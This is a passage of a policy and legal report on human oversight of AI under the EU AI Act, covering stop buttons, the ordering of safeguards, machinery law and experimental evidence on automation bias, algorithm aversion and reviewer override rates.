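Manheim and Homewood's account also suggests why so many systems have a human reviewer. Automatic limits are enough alone only if designers can specify in advance what the system may do in every relevant situation. Car engineers can do this for a fuel injector, which works too fast for a person to supervise anyway, but nobody can write such rules for judging whether someone filled in a benefit form honestly.

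### The stop button and the emergency stop

The stop button is the part of Article 14 that most resembles ordinary machine safety. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines. The button must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must work in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Under section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III, emergency stops must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a manufacturer cannot leave the guard off a press just because the press has a stop button.

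Article 14 has no equivalent sentence. If a provider gave the welfare agency a stop button and a screen of explanations but did not limit how many payments the software could suspend, the missing limit would not in itself breach Article 14. The provider's separate duty to manage risk might still require a limit.

The Machinery Regulation also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner. Stop buttons on many AI systems are similarly limited. The agency's button can prevent further flags, but it does not help claimants whose payments have already stopped.

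A safe stop is also harder to define for the benefits software than for a press, which is usually safe when it stands still. If the software halts, continuing payments best protects claimants, while suspending them best protects the agency's budget. Article 14 requires a "safe state" but doesn't specify whose safety counts.

Two other machinery rules are at odds with the AI Act's reliance on alertness. One tells manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", while Article 14 relies on people to monitor a system for anomalies during its use. The machinery rule is meant to spare operators fatigue and stress, so it isn't a direct judgment on how well people monitor. The other is a safety rule that requires manufacturers to design control systems so that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. A reviewer missing something at the end of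 a long shift is a very foreseeable error.

### Does the AI Act rank its own safeguards?

The Act comes closest to a ranking in its rules on risk management. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and overall. It lists three kinds of measure:

- (a) eliminating or reducing risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible;
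- (b) where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate;
- (c) information for deployers and, where appropriate, training.

The EU AI Act's risk management measures closely match the three-step method's safe design, protective measures and information for users. Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, noticed the resemblance in the Commission's 2021 draft and read the measures as a sequence. To stop a language model from producing toxic text, for example, a developer would first fine-tune the model, then add a filter if that were not enough, and finally give users information and any appropriate training.

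Two other EU product laws make the sequence mandatory. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to apply its three steps "in the order given". Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to work "in the following order of priority": safe design and manufacture, then protective measures, including alarms if necessary, and then safety information and any training. Article 9 of the AI Act has a very similar list to the medical one, but it requires only that providers ensure "the following" and doesn't mention an order of priority.

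Article 9 still implies some of the order. Point (b) applies to risks that the provider cannot eliminate, so the provider presumably has to try elimination first. But Article 9 doesn't place human oversight anywhere on the list. A stop button could be a control measure under (b), much as Guide 51 lists emergency stops alongside guards. A course on automation bias would be training under (c).

Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Employers similarly use the lower tiers of the hierarchy, which include administrative controls, for risks that remain after they have applied the higher tiers. But "in particular" does not mean "only", so the paragraph doesn't forbid a provider from relying on oversight for a risk that a better design would have removed.

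The two articles are also circular when read together. Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup for risks that remain once a provider has met the other requirements, which include human oversight. Article 14(2) directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the other requirements, which include Article 9, have been applied. Each therefore appears to come after the other. Providers can cope with this in practice because Article 9 requires them to repeat the risk management process and consider how the requirements interact, but they still have no clear rule about which comes first.

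The partial ranking in Article 9 applies only to providers, and only to risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the welfare agency gives each caseworker 400 flags a day, the provider can warn against it but cannot hire more caseworkers. The agency has its own duties under Article 26, which do not require it to consider engineered limits before relying on staff.

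### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

It is also unclear how much a provider must do through design before relying on people. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Read strictly, this could oblige a company to keep spending money for ever smaller gains. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued for a reasonableness test instead. The final text replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible".

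Legal scholars disagree about the effect. Some think the legislators abandoned the strict standard, so that a provider may now stop once the next measure would cost more than the harm it would prevent. They cite the Act's aim of promoting innovation and note that the legislators also softened Article 9 elsewhere, for example by limiting it to "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

There are good arguments for a stricter reading. The European Parliament proposed an explicit reasonableness test for this paragraph, and the final text left it out. In ordinary language, a measure is technically feasible if engineers can build it, whether or not it is worth the money. The words "where appropriate" give providers more latitude, but in Article 9 they apply to control measures and training, not to design.

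A related dispute is whether a useful system may carry more risk than a trivial one. The Medical Device Regulation takes usefulness into account by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Article 9 mentions no such balance, and scholars disagree about whether the word "acceptable" leaves room for one.

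The choice of standard affects human oversight because the provider pays to redesign the software, while the deployer pays the reviewers. A provider that weighed only its own costs could very cheaply add a line to the manual telling the deployer to check every flag. On the strict reading, the provider would also have to make every feasible design improvement.

Technical standards may reduce the uncertainty. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German technical association VDE, describes EN 18228, a new European standard that turns the Act's requirements into a structured process for identifying, assessing and controlling risks. The European standards bodies are addressing human oversight, logging and transparency in a separate standard.

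An order of priority in the risk management standard would matter a good deal, because once the EU formally recognises a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers would still be free not to follow the order, since they can prove compliance in other ways. A general standard is also unlikely to specify how much risk is acceptable, since that differs between a benefits office and a hospital.

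### Why machinery has its own route

AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that stops a forklift truck when it detects a person, will come under an explicit order of priority. Such systems were due to fall under both the AI Act and machinery law, but in July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of the Act's main regime. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

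The Commission will write the corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027. Until the EU has machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

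The European Trade Union Confederation objected to the change in an article for Social Europe. It describes a forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to show why the system failed. The confederation makes three main complaints:

- The Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act.
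- Standards can explain a legal requirement but cannot create one.
- Nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards across.

The first complaint is overstated. The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software against tampering, and it sets limits for machines that learn. It also requires certain learning machines to keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year. Those data might not help the forklift driver, because they serve only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for them. The confederation has a stronger case on training data and bias, because the Regulation lacks detailed rules on them like those in the AI Act.

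The confederation also describes the wait until August 2028 as a two-year limbo. The transfer did not cause all of that wait. Keeping machinery in the AI Act would not have ended it any sooner, because the Act's own duties for AI in products will not apply until then either.

The third complaint is harder to answer before the Commission has written the delegated acts. However, the list of provisions those acts must reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign people to oversight. Machinery law regulates manufacturers, so any such duty on the forklift driver's employer would have to come from workplace safety law.

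However, the transfer could make the rules on ranking safeguards stricter. The three steps "in the order given" apply to every machine the Regulation covers. If the Commission adds human oversight to the same annex, manufacturers will presumably have to fit it into that order. They could not then offer an attentive supervisor in place of a guard they could have built. The Medical Device Regulation sets a similar order for AI in medical devices. Software that helps decide on benefits, loans or jobs usually has no product law of its own, so only the order implied by Article 9 applies to it.

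## How often do human reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Human oversight reduces risk only if people notice when the AI is wrong, and experiments differ widely on how often they do. When an AI gave the wrong answer, inexperienced radiologists in one study reached the right one about a fifth of the time, while clinicians in another did so about two-thirds of the time. Reviewers also overrule AI systems that are right, so a bank or hospital can catch many errors and still make worse decisions than the software would alone.

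### The arithmetic of review

Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override.

As a share of all decisions, review removes *e* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. It lowers the total only if:

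*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 loan decisions and employees review every one. They catch 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly change 2% of the right ones.

| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 200 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 300 | 60 |
| Correct decisions wrongly changed | 190 | 198 |
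| Errors after review | 490 | 258 |

With the worse software, 10,000 reviews remove a net ten errors. With the better software, equally careful employees more than double the number of errors, because they have only 100 errors to find and 9,900 correct decisions they might wrongly override. The break-even error rate is *e* = *f* / (*d* + *f*), or about 4.8% here. Employees who never overrode a correct decision would help at any error rate. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias, which lowers *d*, but does not mention wrong overrides.

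This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is much worse than calling a healthy patient back for another scan. If catching one error made up for ten wrong overrides, the 40 catches by reviewers of the better software would outweigh their 198 wrong overrides. Weighting errors by harm can also make the case for review weaker, since a nurse who dismisses a genuine alarm may do far more harm than one who responds to a false alarm.

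The calculation also leaves out the reviewers' time and treats *d* as fixed. In practice, the share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on how common errors are.

### Why people check less as the AI improves

Reviewers have less reason to keep looking for mistakes when they find one in every thousand files than when they find one in every ten. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models review as a search of an AI's draft for an error that may not be there. The longer reviewers look, the more likely they are to find an error if there is one, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. A sensible reviewer stops when the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the effort.

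In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present and ten minutes to fix it. An error that gets through costs 600 minutes of work later. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is five minutes multiplied by the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. Lijo's formulas give these results:

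| AI's error rate | Checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Drafts still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

The share of errors caught falls from 92% to 15% even though the reviewer behaves sensibly throughout. Between error rates of 10% and 1%, a better AI saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. A reviewer who catches a small share of errors may therefore be responding reasonably to a good AI, and a regulator who saw only the catch rate could not tell this from negligence.

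The result depends on who bears the loss from a missed error. Lijo's reviewer takes the full 600 minutes into account, but a welfare caseworker may lose little or nothing when an honest claimant's payments stop. If the reviewer counted a missed error as only 60 minutes, the threshold for checking would rise to 10%, so they would not check an AI that was wrong in one case out of eleven.

Reviewers can also underestimate how often the AI is wrong. In the model, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value lets through up to ten times as many errors, while appearing to work faster. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures from US company filings. When Lijo told it the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

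That experiment gives only weak evidence about people. Even with accurate information, the AI switched between checking everything and checking nothing, whereas the model predicts that effort changes gradually. The model also assumes that every correction is right, so it includes *d* but not *f*.

### When reviewers follow bad advice

Studies of people mostly find that wrong advice does real damage. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. If they had also introduced errors into 2% of the correct replies, their review would have reduced the total number of errors only if the AI had been wrong in roughly 6% or more of its drafts.

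Omissions are probably among the hardest errors to catch, because everything on the page may be true. A doctor reading a fluent note about a consultation has to remember that the patient also mentioned an allergy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether a second AI could catch such omissions. When the AI gave each note a score, it could barely tell a complete note from one with a missing fact. It did better when it first listed the important facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete ones. At those rates, if fewer than about 9% of notes had an omission, most of the flags would be false.

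People can follow an AI's hiring advice closely even when it is biased. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had tested the CVs beforehand to make sure these four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had set.

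Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the supposed AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants chose a white majority about 90% of the time, and they chose a non-white majority about as often when it recommended only non-white candidates. The researchers also tried a milder bias copied from real language models, and found no statistically significant difference between the AI's recommendations and participants' choices.

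Doubting the AI's recommendations didn't fully stop participants from being influenced by them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

The study's design probably made it easy to go along with the AI. The four suitable candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie. Each shortlist could be defensible by itself, because the discrimination lay in the pattern across many shortlists, and each participant saw only four. A recruiter who reviews candidates one at a time could miss the same pattern. The participants were not mainly professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

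Participants weren't always attentive either. In 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, or 15%, they chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, so the results describe people who were paying at least some attention.

Experienced professionals make similar mistakes. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a language model and a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the model handled badly. These consultants finished faster than those without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have thought careful checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment. Lijo says the published data don't show which explanation is right.

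*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. According to the paper, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (a figure that probably refers to odds), while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

### Automation bias among radiologists

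Researchers still use the definition of automation bias that Mosier and colleagues wrote during the cockpit research of the 1990s. For example, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice in hiring, uses it.

A 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

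The last column below applies the review arithmetic to those 40 mammograms, on which the supposed AI had an error rate of 30%.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI, by about one percentage point. The other two groups would have done better by accepting every rating. They missed most of the wrong ratings and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

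These figures do not translate directly into hospital practice. The researchers scripted the errors, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong on 30% of scans. They also counted a rating as correct only if it was in the right category, so some errors may have made little difference to a patient. But a more accurate product might not make radiologists more vigilant, because it would give them fewer errors to find and, if Lijo's model is right, less reason to check for them.

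### When reviewers reject good advice

People can also trust an AI too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the largest experiment here. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

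The experiment had three stages:

1. A separate group of 528 people acted as applicants. They added up numbers, as a test of work performance, and decided how much borrowed money to repay.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well these applicants would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men. A "fair" version left both out.
3. Each professional chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had advice from the fair AI and some had advice from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

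The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, the professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

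Even weak influence was enough to cause discrimination. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. That describes the low rate of agreement well, but the professionals rejected much useful advice and did not reject discriminatory advice any more often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

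The experiment also raises the question of what counts as an error. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one. In the banking task, the generic AI was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, although the researchers did not check either figure on fresh data. A loan officer could therefore make a profitable choice that was also discriminatory. The rate at which reviewers catch errors can be calculated only after someone decides whether to count that choice as correct. The professionals asked for more guidance on when to override the AI, and in interviews they tended to put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness.

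The professionals followed the AI much less closely than the online participants in the American hiring experiment. One possible reason is that the American participants had four equally good candidates and little besides the AI's recommendation to separate them. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, income, education and interview score, and many of the professionals had clear preferences about these factors.

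Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians who could consult a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. However, the physicians had to decide what to ask the model rather than review a diagnosis it had already made, so the trial measured how well they used the tool as well as how well they judged its answers.

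Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a randomised trial found GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It adds that the benefit may be larger when doctors receive training or use the AI as part of a collaborative workflow.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot by comparing their notes from consultations with and without its help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in the diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. One would also expect this result if the physicians had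 largely ignored the chatbot, or if they and the chatbot usually agreed. The comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians caught.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues compared more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), it found that people and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell on tasks that involved making decisions and rose on tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two also tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and to improve it where the AI was not.

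The review arithmetic may explain this. When the AI is clearly better than its reviewer, it is right in most of their disagreements, so a reviewer who often overrides it will do harm. But the meta-analysis sets a demanding standard, because a doctor with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than a doctor without one. For a hospital that will not let software diagnose patients by itself, the comparison with an unaided doctor may matter more.

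### A case where review worked

Human review clearly improved on the AI in a laboratory study of knee injuries. Researchers at a Beijing hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament from 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. Half the clinicians started with the AI. The study produced 8,000 pairs of readings.

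The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with the AI. The AI by itself was right in about 91% of the readings, so the combination was better than either. The researchers' figures can be split according to whether the AI was right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians correct without AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians correct with AI | 99% | 67% |

Here *e* was about 9%, *d* was 67% and *f* was less than 1%, so review removed about six errors for every hundred readings and added fewer than one.

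The study still found automation bias. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone changed to the AI's wrong answer. These cases made up 45.5% of clinicians' mistakes with the AI, but total mistakes fell from roughly 1,020 without the AI to 290 with it. In 833 readings, a clinician changed from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

Several features of the task probably helped. Everything a clinician needed was on the screen, and a reading took only about nine seconds with the AI. The researchers had explained the AI's weaknesses, shown examples of its mistakes and displayed how confident it was in each diagnosis. Most importantly, clinicians working alone were right in 77% of the cases that the AI got wrong, so they had the skill to recognise its errors. A clerk with no independent way to judge whether a jobseeker will find work could be just as conscientious and still catch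 almost none of an AI's mistakes.

Reviewers may not know how the AI affects them. All 20 of the clinicians interviewed after the test denied that the AI had misled them. An organisation therefore cannot find out how well its reviewers perform just by asking them.

### Override rates and review times in practice

Outside the laboratory, organisations often do not know which of an AI's outputs were wrong, so they cannot calculate how many errors their staff caught. They can more easily measure the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. This rate has been very low in several public systems.

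- **Poland.** From 2014 to 2019, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but official figures indicated that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.
- **VioGén.** Spanish police use this system to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. An outside audit published in 2022 reported that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.
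- **RisCanvi.** Prison staff in Catalonia use this system to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They reportedly disagreed with it in only about 3% of cases.

Durham's police force in England used a similar tool, HART, to estimate a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers had the final decision on matters such as whether a suspect could join a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the software. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards this as a classic case of automation bias.

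The American health insurer Cigna is the best-known example of very fast review. Its software compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each diagnosis, and passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches. In 2023, journalists citing internal records reported that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was a simple tool for sorting routine claims and that the reviews took place after patients had received their treatment.

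### Why a low override rate does not prove automation bias

A reviewer who almost never overrides the AI might be careless, or the AI might almost never be wrong. In the terms used above, the override rate is:

(*e* × *d*) + ((1 − *e*) × *f*)

The share of decisions that reviewers override doesn't show what share of errors they catch. Suppose two welfare agencies each override 2% of their software's decisions, and their staff never change a correct one. At the first agency, the software is wrong in 2% of cases and staff catch every error. At the second, it is wrong in 20% of cases and staff catch only a tenth of the errors.

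If the AI's error rate is known, an override rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers caught and corrected, because they cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change. If a tenth of the Polish profiles were wrong and clerks changed 0.6% of them, the clerks corrected at most 6% of the errors. If only one profile in 200 was wrong, they could have corrected every error. Similarly, VioGén's 5% override rate would be far too low if the system was wrong in a third of its cases, and quite possibly too high if it was wrong in one in a hundred.

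An organisation can estimate an AI's error rate by asking experts to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. This takes a lot of work if the system is very accurate. Lijo calculates that an auditor would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.85%. Some outcomes take years to appear, or never do. If police protect a woman because VioGén rated her at high risk, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

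Even where an AI is often wrong, a low override rate can have causes other than automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that staff may fear the consequences of overruling the system if it later turns out to be right. A caseworker with that fear may spot an error and keep quiet. Others may lack the time to look into a case or the specialist knowledge to challenge a result. These problems call for different solutions, and an inspector could not tell from the override rate which of them was the cause.

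A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. The European hiring and lending professionals often went against the AI's advice, partly to suit their own prejudices.

Review times can be more revealing when they are very short. Nobody can read a patient's medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported average is right, Cigna's doctors cannot have examined most of those claims individually, however accurate the software was. A longer time would not show that they had, because a doctor might leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

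## How do the rules deal with automation bias, and do the remedies work?

The AI Act addresses automation bias only briefly, in Article 14(4)(b). Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act does not expressly require anyone to reduce that tendency. Awareness does not reliably prevent the bias, since people in experiments still followed bad advice after receiving training or warnings. Some other remedies look more promising, though the case for them depends more on reasoning than on trials.

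### What Article 14(4)(b) asks for

The word "remain" suggests that mentioning automation bias once in induction training is not enough. The Act defines automation bias more simply than psychologists do. Its definition clearly covers a recruiter who follows a bad ranking, but less clearly covers a doctor who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, a systematic error in human judgment. The Commission put the rule in the first draft in April 2021, and Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why. The Act names no other cognitive bias. It omits algorithm aversion, although the Joint Research Centre's experiment found that recruiters and bankers rejected a lot of useful AI advice.

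### The provider has the duty, but the deployer controls many of the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier list the causes that psychologists have proposed for automation bias, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. A provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls most of the rest, but Article 14(4)(b) does not apply to deployers.

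Clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the software's result. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A better interface from the software company would not have solved any of these problems.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that measures to raise awareness have to work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and support, should cover the causes of automation bias that deployers control. This is plausible, but a deployer could reply that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

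Courts could also read Article 14(4)(b) more loosely, as a duty to try rather than to succeed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the Act's weakened duty on AI literacy as this kind of duty, an obligation of means. Under that reading, a provider could comply by giving a warning, even if nobody heeded it.

### Too much doubt can also do harm

Measures against automation bias could make reviewers too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider has an incentive to encourage such suspicion, for instance by telling overseers that it doubts the system's output. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions then suffer the consequences of any wrong overrides.

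This could happen at the bank in the earlier calculation, where employees reduced 500 errors to 490. Suppose a new warning makes them catch 50% of the errors instead of 40%, but also makes them wrongly change 4% of the correct decisions instead of 2%. The warning would reduce automation bias, but total errors would rise from 490 to 630, because employees would miss 250 errors and add 380.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may prefer some extra human mistakes to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, which could justify the Act's one-sided approach. That preference is reasonable for judges' decisions but harder to defend for an insulin pump.

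### Why a breach is hard to prove

Awareness is a state of mind, which courts can establish, as they do with criminal intent. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that an authority could instead use automation bias as evidence that awareness measures had failed.

A single decision rarely reveals automation bias. If a recruiter rejects a good candidate whom the software ranked low, the recruiter may have deferred to the software, or may have read the CV and made the same mistake independently. Psychologists need many decisions, usually from an experiment, to tell the difference. Re-enacting an employer's whole process after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the most practical evidence would come from expert witnesses, who could examine the overseers' instructions and the time stamps on their decisions.

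People may also disagree about what the right decision was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a provider tells an employer that its recruitment software is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer might reasonably think the shortlist fair. The provider's threshold doesn't settle the question under EU discrimination law, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. An authority that cannot show the shortlist was wrong will struggle to show that automation bias led the overseer to accept it.

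### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 14(4)(b) applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk because of their use. The provider makes this assessment itself. The system must not profile people, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting visa documents into folders.
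- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption does not account for automation bias. For example, software might flag an essay that a teacher marked lower than similar essays. The software cannot change the mark, but the teacher may raise it simply because of the flag. If the provider has claimed the exemption, Article 14(4)(b) does not require the provider to make the teacher aware of this danger. No authority reviews the provider's assessment that the exemption applies before the software goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b)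 before claiming the exemption.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would close much of this gap. Under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. Software that refers a benefits official to the relevant law may count as preparatory, but software that recommends a decision on a particular claim does not, because it plays a decisive role in the outcome.

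The teacher's software could still qualify for the exemption under the draft. The draft says that a person who reviews a completed assessment after the AI has flagged it must do so in a "meaningful and comprehensive" way, considering the original material as well as the AI's result. But the provider claims the exemption before selling the product, when it cannot yet know whether teachers will review their marks this way.

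The EDPS instead advises organisations to presume that a system is making the decisions if staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to supervise it accordingly.

### Other legal techniques

Laws can also deal with automation bias without mentioning it. The table compares four techniques from the AI Act and California's privacy regulations.

| Technique | How it could help | What an inspector can check |
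|---|---|---|
| Competence and authority (AI Act, Article 26) | The overseer can recognise an error and is free to correct it | Qualifications, training records, who may approve an override |
| Required analysis (California) | The reviewer has to consider other relevant information as well as the output | Written reasons, documents opened, time spent |
| Two-person check (AI Act, Article 14(5)) | A second person may catch a false match that the first accepted | Whether two people confirmed the match |
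| Record-keeping (AI Act, Articles 12 and 26) | Patterns of agreement become visible | Logs of outputs and overrides |

Competence is the best-supported remedy. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the supposed AI was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found an even larger difference. Its odds ratio of 0.09 for training level suggests that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more senior trainees. The sample was small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of scans.

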